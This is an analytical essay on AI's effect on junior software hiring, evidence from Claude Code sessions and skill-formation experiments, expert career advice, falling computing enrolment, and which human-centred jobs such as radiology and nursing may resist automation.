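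Meanwhile, the ability to code has become less distinctive. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that Anthropic's non-technical staff used AI for coding about twice per person per month in August 2025 and 90 times in May 2026. In three or four hours, a salesperson built a business dashboard that would once have taken engineers several days. A beginner who can offer only working code now competes with non-technical staff as well as with AI agents.

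### What the critics said

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises what outside researchers told the Guardian about the study. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said Anthropic had written the study as a company that wants to sell shares, and that no independent auditor had assessed it. Anthropic was then preparing for its stock market listing.

Posada's point about motive applies more to some parts of the study than to others. A company about to sell shares benefits from showing that its product makes staff more productive, and the six-to-one ratio looks chosen to impress. The junior share of technical hires is a simple count from personnel records, so it is hard to get badly wrong. Whether AI caused that share to fall is less certain. A famous company with plenty of money can attract experienced people, and one that triples in size in a year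 needs people who can work without much supervision. Anthropic might have hired fewer juniors for those reasons even without its agents.

The economists warn that the employees who adopt new tools are not a random group. They also list the company's measures to protect staff, such as share ownership and moving people into new roles, but write that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

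Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to move software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University doubted that AI explains the state of the wider job market. In a paper still under review, he found that conditions in AI-exposed jobs were getting worse before ChatGPT appeared. He also suspected some employers of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

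### Other explanations

Frank's timing argument is strong for the early part of the decline. Young people's employment in exposed jobs began to fall behind in 2023, when chatbots could write little more than short pieces of code and few companies had reorganised around them. Several other things happened to software companies in those years.

Very low interest rates in 2020 and 2021 made it easy to fund start-ups and hire ahead of need, but rates then rose quickly and money became expensive. In 2025 SignalFire itself blamed much of the fall in junior hiring on a correction after the overhiring of 2020 to 2022, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025). Start-ups at their first large investment round were on average 20% smaller than in 2020.

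From 2022, a change in tax law also required American companies to spread the deduction for developers' pay over five years instead of taking it all in the year they paid it. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers could deduct only about $100,000 in the first year. At the 21% rate, it owed $189,000 in tax on the remaining $900,000, even though it had made no profit. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in July 2025. The rule probably discouraged hiring, but it made developers of every age more expensive, and the gap for young workers widened further after it ended.

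Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of the rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in percentage points | Range |
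|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already argued in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates are a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked. Overhiring by technology companies can't fully explain the gap either, because it remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations. And SignalFire's 65% fall at big companies is measured from 2019, before the boom, so it is far more than a return to normal.

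Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for degrees halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so anything that hurt graduates in general, such as too many of them competing for too few office jobs, would look like an effect of AI. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's actual effect. AI models and students both learn from written material, so AI may be hurting graduates because it has learned what universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that the gap comes from something other than AI hurting graduates.

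The results also need caution because the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and the economists call their results descriptive rather than proof that AI is the cause. The most reasonable reading is that cheap money, overhiring and tax started the decline in junior software jobs, and that AI has caused a growing part of it, especially since coding agents became reliable in late 2025. AI's effect matters more for a student choosing a career now, because interest rates can fall again but AI models are unlikely to get worse at coding.

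### What this means in India

If American companies have moved beginners' work abroad, some of the jobs missing from ADP's records may have gone to young Indians like those in Kamath's audience. Studies of American jobs can't settle whether this happened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their results broadly held up when they considered outsourcing, so offshoring probably explains only part of the gap.

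India's IT services companies do software work for other businesses, much of it writing and maintaining code to clients' requirements. That is closer to the American programmer's job than to the developer's, so coding agents should threaten it more. A company that charges for its engineers' hours also loses income when the work takes fewer hours, unless it can find more work or charge in another way. But an Indian graduate costs much less than an American one, so an employer saves less by using an agent instead. Clients may also order projects that used to be too expensive.

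The American numbers are therefore a poor guide to how fast hiring will change in Bangalore. An Indian student would learn more from how many graduates the big IT companies hire each year and what work they give them. A drop in campus hiring would be an earlier warning than layoffs, as it was in the United States.

### Who becomes senior

Hochstein objects to Anthropic's hiring because companies that want experienced engineers depend on somebody having hired those engineers as beginners. If the whole industry stops taking on juniors, it will eventually run out of seniors. The Stanford results suggest why books and courses can't easily fill the gap. Employment has grown for experienced workers in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from colleagues, but has fallen for young workers in jobs that rely on written knowledge.

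Junior engineers used to learn how a whole system fitted together by fixing small errors and writing simple features. This work offset part of the expense of training them. Now an agent can do these small jobs for less, so employers get less work in return for what they spend on training.

Even an employer that sees the problem may not want to solve it itself. Suppose a junior engineer costs a company $50,000 a year more than their work is worth for two years, then brings in $40,000 a year more than their salary. The company needs another two and a half years to recover its $100,000. If the engineer leaves after the third year, the company has lost $60,000 and a competitor gets a trained engineer. Companies would all be better off if they all trained beginners, but each does best when the others do the training.

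Some employers still see reasons to hire juniors. Matt Garman, then running Amazon's cloud computing business, argued in August 2025 that juniors are among a company's cheapest employees and the keenest to use AI tools. He added that if a company stops hiring them, in ten years it will have nobody who has learned the trade. The argument about pay has weakened since, because employers now compare a junior's salary with the price of an agent as well as with a senior's salary. The argument about training still holds for any company that expects to need engineers in ten years and can persuade the juniors it trains to stay.

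In June, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also urged other employers to retrain people and redesign early-career roles around AI instead of cutting jobs by default. In a redesigned role, a beginner might write specifications, test what agents produce and investigate failures with a senior colleague, practising judgment from the start. This seems sensible, but it requires senior colleagues' attention, which Anthropic says it lacks, and the company's own junior share still fell.

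How much the lost training matters depends on whether AI automates all of software engineering, as Amodei forecasts, and when. If it takes eight years to become a senior engineer, the juniors companies don't hire in 2026 would have been senior engineers in 2034. If AI can do software engineering from end to end by then, nobody will need them, so a company that believes his forecast has little reason to train anyone. If AI still needs experienced people to direct it, there will be too few of them, and those who managed to enter the field during these years could be very well paid.

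## Whether a young person should still learn to program

The evidence from 2026 suggests that programming is still worth learning alongside another subject, but that anyone who plans to make a living from coding alone is taking a large risk. Amodei did not tell anyone to stop learning to code, though a student who saw only a headline such as "Coding is going away first" might think he did. His forecast is about who will write programs for employers, and people also learn to program for other reasons.

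### Three reasons to learn

Many students learn to program to earn a living writing code. Amodei's forecast undermines that plan. If AI writes nearly all new code, employers have little reason to pay someone who only writes code for decisions already made, and the fall in junior hiring suggests that some have already stopped.

People also learn to program so that they can direct AI and check its work. If Amodei's forecast is right, this reason will become stronger for a while, because AI will write more code that needs checking. If AI later does software engineering from end to end, as he also predicts, employers will no longer need a person to check it. The value of learning for this purpose therefore depends on how long people are still needed to check AI's code.

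Finally, programming can train a person's thinking. A computer does exactly what the program tells it to, so a programmer who hasn't decided what happens to a refund claim made a day after the 30-day limit soon discovers the gap. This reason holds even if the forecast is right, just as schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. But it justifies a course or two rather than a four-year degree, and mathematics can offer much the same benefit.

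### 400,000 sessions with Claude Code

The largest body of evidence on what people need to know to direct AI comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool it studied. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session the person wrote about four prompts, and each prompt set off around ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command. People used 56% of the sessions to write, fix or test code, and the rest to run software, make plans, analyse data or write documents.

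Anthropic had AI models read the transcripts. One model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the person or Claude made each one. Planning decisions settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions settle which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This is close to the division between engineering and coding, though Claude was already making about 30% of the planning decisions.

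Claude also rated each person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating described their expertise in the task, whatever their job. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they could state exactly which rules a Python script must enforce and notice the case it got wrong.

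Experts got more work out of each prompt. A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. But much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions and 13% more output, which compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output.

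To measure success, the company used a model to judge from the transcript whether the person had fully or partly achieved their goal. A stricter measure, "verified success", required the model to judge the session a full success and find hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. The table compares sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, by people in the same broad occupational group. "Trouble" means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

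| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The low rates of verified success don't mean that most sessions failed, since many successful sessions leave no hard evidence. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit, and years of specialisation add a little more.

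Occupation made less difference. A model inferred it in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary. It was told not to assume that people who were coding did so for a living. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Managers may be good at delegating, or they may be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

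### Why programming knowledge still counts

These results suggest that knowing a field is more useful than knowing only how to code. Intermediate users were roughly twice as likely as novices to achieve verified success, while working in software raised the chance by about a sixth. At the clothes shop, someone who understands refunds can tell Claude that a claim on day 31 is too late and will notice if the new page accepts one. A programmer who has never dealt with refunds can read all the code without seeing that the rule is wrong.

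But the study doesn't separate knowledge of a field from knowledge of programming. In programming tasks, the expertise that Claude rates is largely programming knowledge, as the Rust example shows. A person's occupation also doesn't show whether they can code. A biologist who has written programs for ten years counts as a scientist, and people outside software who choose to use a coding agent probably know more about computers than their colleagues do.

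The two groups may also have been attempting different tasks. A lawyer's script that flags missing clauses in contracts is probably easier to finish than a change to a bank's payment system. Passing tests also counted as hard evidence of success, though that is a low standard for code that has to last. The shop's refund specialist, for example, might never think to ask what happens when the payment company is slow to reply.

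Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so one rating could affect the other. When a session goes badly for reasons outside the user's control, the user may start to sound confused and Claude may correct them more often, and both would lower the expertise rating. This could explain part of the link between expertise and success. Anthropic checked the ratings against automatic records and against a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions, but it admits that the transcripts may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. It also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

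The safest conclusion is that people who know what they want, and can tell when they haven't got it, do better with coding agents than people who don't. Experiments are needed to find out how much programming they have to know to do that.

### What happens to skill when AI writes the code

Deskilling means losing a skill, or never gaining it, because AI does the work that would have provided practice. Amodei told Kamath about Anthropic studies in which whether people lost skill depended on how they used AI. He was probably referring to an experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme with Alex Tamkin, who works at the company. It was published less than four weeks before the podcast came out.

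Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. They had 35 minutes to write both a timer that kept printing the seconds while other parts of the program ran and code that fetched records and handled any that were missing. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the whole answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

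According to Anthropic's summary, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

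Scores varied greatly within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
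| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who relied on the assistant for code or fixes averaged about 33%. The 12 who used it to understand what they were doing averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. People who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything, and scored 26 points higher.

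This fits what Amodei told Kamath but doesn't prove him right. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who are good at learning may be more inclined to ask about concepts. The groups are tiny, and the score of 86% comes from two people. The quiz immediately followed the task, so it couldn't show whether the difference lasted. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior. They were learning a new tool, which is easier than learning to program.

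It may be hard to learn without AI when it is available. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

### Later experiments

Shen and Tamkin's assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an old model by the end of 2026. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to current practice. They asked 54 computing students to build a web-based variation on noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

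Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did about as well as the other students, because they started from better code but understood less of it. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the students who had used the agent did worse.

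Among students who used the agent, previous knowledge did not affect how well they completed the first task, but it strongly predicted how well they understood the result. A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished game couldn't have told the novices from the experienced students. Students who reviewed and accepted the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted everything without review, but they still fell short of the average for students who had written the code themselves.

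The students knew they understood less and still preferred the agent. One asked what the point of learning all this was when AI could build it.

Beginners show a similar pattern. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 Australian computing students, mostly in their first year, three short tasks in the language C. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the code, against 69% for those who had only web search. They did worse on questions about the work, scoring 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the students with ChatGPT had learned less in the first place. However, some questions asked about details of the code the students had submitted, which people remember better if they typed it themselves.

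In an experiment outside programming, however, access to AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who had not, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most had used it to explain things. Those who had it write the essay for them lost their advantage by the second week.

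The subject may explain part of the difference. A good explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but finding the fault in a program, like playing an instrument, depends more on practice than on explanation. Even so, in both kinds of experiment, the students who asked for explanations retained more of what they had learned.

Better evidence that it matters how students use AI comes from an experiment that assigned them different kinds of AI tutor. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes the trial, which involved about a thousand secondary-school mathematics pupils. An ordinary AI tutor raised their practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had a tutor. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, and those pupils showed no detectable loss in the exam.

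Fan reviews many such studies and concludes that none can show whether AI is reducing skill across the population. The experiments are small and short, and the large data sets on AI use don't record what people can do without it. It is still fairly clear that students should write the code themselves while they are learning, and ask AI to explain things rather than to finish the exercise.

### What Anthropic's own engineers feared

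People who could already program worried about losing their skills. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it, but more than half thought they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work.

Some engineers said they no longer picked up what they used to learn while tracking down a hard bug by hand, when they would read documents and code that didn't help with the bug but showed them how the system worked. Anthropic calls the larger worry a "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires checking its work, which takes the skills that people may lose by using Claude. One senior engineer relied on knowing what the right answer should look like, and had learned that by doing software engineering "the hard way". Another occasionally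 did a task by hand to stay sharp, despite knowing that Claude could do it.

Other staff were less concerned. One admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. Another said that people who worry about getting rusty assume coding will one day return to the way it was, and didn't believe it would. These are reasonable answers from people with years of experience, but they are less reassuring for a beginner, who has no earlier skills to recover.

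The survey recorded opinions rather than measured skill, and the answers were not anonymous. People with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to reply. Claude has improved a great deal since, so staff now delegate much more to it.

Weak skills would also make checking slower. In the earlier example, an engineer whose AI did 95% of a task became about 6.9 times as productive. If the engineer understands the code poorly and needs twice as long to check it, that figure falls to about 4.2. Programming knowledge can therefore be valuable even to someone who rarely writes programs, as long as a person still has to check the AI's work.

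### What other people advise

Well-known people in AI give young people advice that sounds contradictory. Jack Clark, Amodei's co-founder, tells them to avoid "rote programming" and to choose degrees that involve "synthesis across a whole variety of subjects", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code*. He thinks the important thing is to know which questions to ask and to sense what might come of combining ideas from different disciplines. His own degree was in English literature and creative writing, and he says the history he learned while studying for it has been extremely relevant to AI. But he is one unusually successful graduate, so his career doesn't show how often a literature degree leads to an AI company.

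Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, also studied literature. She argues that the humanities will matter more than ever because AI models are already very good at science and mathematics, while people will still want to deal with other people. *Anthropic cofounder says studying the humanities will be 'more important than ever'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company looks for good communicators who are kind and curious and have strong people skills. Over half of its staff are in technical roles, so applicants for most of its jobs evidently need more than that. Daniela Amodei also called the number of jobs that AI could do without human help "vanishingly small". This is much more reassuring than what her brother told Kamath less than three weeks later, though she was describing the present and he was forecasting.

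Andrew Ng, a computer scientist whose company DeepLearning.AI teaches online courses, takes the opposite side. In his letter *Learn the Language of Software*, he writes that people will come to see the advice not to learn programming as "some of the worst career advice ever given". According to 虎嗅网, he repeated this in a July 2026 talk and argued that more people took up programming each time it became easier. This happened with the move from punched cards to keyboards, and again with languages such as COBOL, which some people expected to make programmers unnecessary.

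Ng, however, mostly uses "learning to code" to mean learning to tell a computer exactly what you want, so that AI can write the program. He says people in marketing, law and finance who can do this are outperforming colleagues who can't, and his team expects applicants for marketing jobs to be able to code. His advice is compatible with Clark's, since neither man recommends a career of typing out routine programs.

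Ng disagrees with Dario Amodei mainly about how far AI will go. In another interview reported by 虎嗅网, Ng estimated that AI could do 30–40% of the tasks in many jobs, which would make the remaining tasks more valuable, and said that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can was still decades away. If he is right, people will still be directing computers throughout a 20-year-old's career. If Amodei is right, the history of COBOL is a poor guide, because COBOL did not automate decisions about what to build. The speed of progress in 2026 makes "decades" hard to rely on for software, and Ng has a financial interest in his advice because he sells courses. The advice would still be good, though, for as long as the period between the automation of coding and that of software engineering lasts.

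Carson Gross teaches computer science at Montana State University, and relatives and students often ask him whether to become a programmer. In *Yes, and* (Gross, 2026), he answers yes, because he can't imagine that solving problems with computers, while keeping the solutions from becoming too complicated, will become less valuable. But he warns students not to let AI do their assignments, even though it can. He argues that people who don't write code never learn to read it, and so end up with systems they can't understand or control.

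He also rejects the comparison between AI and compilers. A programmer can predict fairly well what a compiler will produce from a given line, but not what an AI model will produce from a prompt. The model may also add unnecessary complications, which somebody has to notice. The experiments support Gross more than the other three people, since students in Balepur and colleagues' study understood code better when they had written it. His advice is also practical. BYU-Idaho, an American university, already has its computing students spend two semesters learning to code before they use AI, according to its *Why Computer Science Students Spend Two Semesters Learning to Code* (2026).

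### What students are choosing

Many American students have already turned away from computer science. Undergraduate enrolment in computing at four-year institutions was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrolment data from American colleges. In autumn 2025, computing enrolment had fallen at every level, by between 3.6% at one type of college and 14.0% among graduate students, while total enrolment grew by 1.0%, according to the Clearinghouse. Fortune (2026) reported the 3.6% as if it were the fall for the whole field, which exaggerated how much the decline had sped up. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* puts the drop at four-year universities at 8.1% for the whole 2025–26 year, steeper than in any other subject.

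At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025, MarketWatch (2026) reports. The preceding boom was so large that, even after this 17% fall, the university had nearly twice as many computer science students as a decade earlier. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science students in their final year and 34 in the year below.

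Degree counts change more slowly. *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (Bensen, 2026) reports that Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14%. Most of those graduates probably chose their subject by 2024, before coding agents worked well and long before Amodei spoke to Kamath, so his remarks can't have caused the drop. The bad news about junior jobs also began before he made them.

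None of these figures covers India, where most of Kamath's audience lives. They also count only people who major in computing, not everyone who learns to program. The National Student Clearinghouse finds that students are staying in science and technology but moving towards applied, data-focused and health-related courses. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that as fewer students major in computer science, more students in other subjects want to learn some of it. A nursing or economics student who can also program knows a field and has some ability to check what an agent produces, which is probably better in 2026 than having only one of the two.

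## Work with people and work in the physical world

Nursing is close to what Amodei recommended first, human-centred work, whose value depends on relating to other people. He was vague about how long it would last. Northeast Herald's *Anthropic CEO urges youth to choose people-focused careers* quotes him as saying that such tasks "may endure", but those words are not in the transcript. Earlier in the conversation, he did tell Kamath that there was "always going to be some human-centric element", since AI is supposed to benefit humans. But people don't need a human to serve them, as when they buy train tickets from machines.

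### Why a person might keep the job

Humans could keep jobs that involve working with people because customers want a person, because a person has to be answerable for the result, or because AI can't do the work yet. Many jobs are protected by all three reasons, which makes the reasons easy to confuse, but each will last for a different length of time.

Jobs that survive only because AI can't do them yet are the least secure, since a model that can do them could arrive within months. Physical work will probably take longer to automate because companies have to build and deliver robots, prove they are safe, and make them cost less than a worker's wage.

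Only legislatures, regulators and insurers can change the rules about who is responsible for mistakes, and they may do so years after the technology is good enough. A doctor who misses a tumour can lose a licence or be sued, but an AI model can't. These rules may protect fewer jobs than they seem to, because one person could sign off the work of fifty machines.

If AI did everything better than people, a job could be safe only if customers still wanted a person to do it. Crowds still follow human chess champions, although computers have been able to beat them since the 1990s. But customers would also have to be willing to pay more for a person. One way to test a job is to imagine that AI did it equally well for a tenth of the price, and ask how many customers would still choose the person.

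### A nurse, a salesperson, a therapist and a consultant

A nurse has all three protections, but only for part of the working day. According to *Time utilization and perceived psychosocial work environment among staff*, a study of Swedish primary care, nurses spent 42.6% of their time on direct work with patients. They spent the same share of that direct work on the telephone with patients or relatives, so calls took up about 18% of their time. AI may soon be able to handle many of these calls. Changing a dressing or calming a frightened child is much safer from automation. Hospital nurses probably do more physical work than the nurses in this study.

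Most salespeople are less protected from automation. Few customers want a salesperson for company, and the law rarely requires one, so the job depends mainly on AI being worse at selling. Large contracts are an exception because the buyer may want to know who will answer the phone when something goes wrong.

Demand for human therapists depends more on what clients want. Some people will confide only in a person, but others find a machine less embarrassing, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Licensing rules protect the title of therapist more than the work, since people are free to discuss a divorce with a chatbot.

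Consultants sell analysis, which AI can increasingly do, and knowledge of how the client's organisation really works. Amodei told Kamath that this knowledge would stay valuable in the long run. Some clients also want an outside firm to share the blame for an unpopular decision. These are good reasons to keep a senior partner, but they give little reason to keep the graduate who prepares the slides.

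### What radiologists actually do

Amodei's example of lasting human work was the radiologist, a doctor who interprets X-rays and other scans. He told Kamath that AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans and that "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away". But he said the number of radiologists had not fallen, because they now walked patients through the scan and talked to them.

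He was responding to a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

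Amodei was right that radiologists haven't disappeared. Their number in the United States rose 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The number per 100,000 people barely changed, though, rising from 11.1 to 11.5. Training places grew by a third between 2010 and 2025. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and about a fifth of the 7,469 jobs advertised in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days.

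His explanation is much weaker. Langlotz (2025) estimates in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* that radiologists spend 66.7% of their time performing and interpreting scans and 0.2% communicating with patients, or about one minute of an eight-hour day.

That figure understates radiologists' total contact with patients because Langlotz counted procedures, where the patient is in the room, together with reading scans. He also averaged two small studies, one of which followed a single trainee. *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) describes the other, in which an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals around Vancouver. They spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and 43.8% in total on supervising scans, doing procedures, teaching, attending meetings, advising other doctors and caring for patients directly.

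Practice also varies between countries. In *The identity and role of the radiologist in 2020*, a survey of European radiologists, 76% said they regularly met patients face to face, most often during ultrasound examinations. The survey doesn't report how long they spent with patients. *Participant observation of time allocation, direct patient contact and simultaneous activities* found that hospital doctors spent 25.5% of their day shifts in direct contact with patients. If human contact were what protected doctors from AI, radiologists would be among the first to be replaced.

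### Why hospitals still need them

The technical part of the job hasn't gone away either. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Mousa explains that most radiology models look for one condition in one kind of scan, and that their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. These problems are probably shrinking, since she was writing in 2025 and partly about older models. For now AI mostly assists radiologists. A tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to a photo caption in The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

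Law and insurance matter at least as much. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, and Mousa notes that one of them calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

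These rules can change. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won European clearance for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Vara says about 97% of screening images are normal, and European programmes have two readers for each one. The clearance covers only organised screening, and the company's main study tested a different way of using the system. Responsibility can also move to the manufacturer. The maker of IDx-DR, an American eye-screening program, compensates clinics for the program's errors if they have followed the instructions.

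Some managers want to automate faster. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", and argues that this would shift the risk to patients. Both sides have a financial interest, since Katz's hospitals would save money and the article's readers would lose work.

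Rising demand has also protected radiologists. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, Vancouver General's radiologists became 98% more productive at CT scans within a year. Nobody lost a job, because doctors ordered more scans. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Langlotz expects this to happen again. He projects that AI will reduce radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%, and that growth in scanning will more than make up for it. But the number of scans would have to rise by about 49% in five years to offset a 33% cut. CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in the past decade, which is growth of roughly 41% every five years. At that rate, hours would still fall by about 5%. If scanning grew only as fast as the caseloads in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, which rose 25% between 2018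 and early 2025, hours would fall by about a fifth.

Langlotz says his projection is probably at the upper end, since not every hospital will adopt every tool, and the existing shortage would offset some of the fall. But a student who starts medical school now won't become a radiologist until about 2036, well after the five years his projection covers.

The radiologist example therefore supports a different point from Amodei's. A job can survive the automation of its best-known task if it includes other tasks, if cheaper work creates more demand, and if the law requires a person. Software engineers have the first two advantages to some extent, but usually not the third.

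The technologists who operate the scanners are a better example of work that is both physical and human. They position patients, who may be in pain, and get a usable image. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size. Their median pay there is about $142,000, and they don't need a bachelor's degree. Jones works on a hospital's training programmes and wants recruits. The pay is also less impressive than it looks, because the Bay Area is expensive.

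### How well social skills pay

The best-known evidence for Amodei's advice is *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, by the Harvard economist David Deming. Deming found that between 1980 and 2012, jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce, while jobs involving a lot of mathematics but less interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Workers who combined social and technical skills did best. Powell (2017) reports that their jobs grew by 7.2 points and their wages by 26%, while wages in technical jobs with little social contact rose only about a quarter as much. This fits Amodei's suggestion of mixing human contact with analytical skills better than it fits choosing one over the other.

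Deming explains the pattern with a model in which workers trade tasks. Suppose Asha writes a report in two hours and a budget in six, and Ben does the reverse. If each produces both, each works eight hours. If Asha writes both reports and Ben does both budgets, each works four hours. The trade is worthwhile only if each spends less than four hours explaining what they need, and people with good social skills explain and understand faster.

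AI could weaken this argument, because Asha can now give her budget to an agent and may not need Ben. Deming also assumed in 2017 that computers were "still very poor at simulating human interaction" (quoted in The Journalist's Resource). That is no longer true of conversation in text or speech, so wages from before 2012 are a poor guide to wages after 2026.

Newer research is still fairly encouraging about the skills themselves. In February, the economist David Autor told his students at MIT that interpersonal skills "may be rising in importance" (slides for *Dimensions of skill*, 2026). AEI's *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World* (2025) describes an experiment in which 249 people led both human teams and teams of AI agents. Each team member held part of the information, and the leader had to draw it out. People who led the agents well tended to lead humans well too, so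 practice at working with people may also help with managing AI models, which Amodei listed among the things that might remain.

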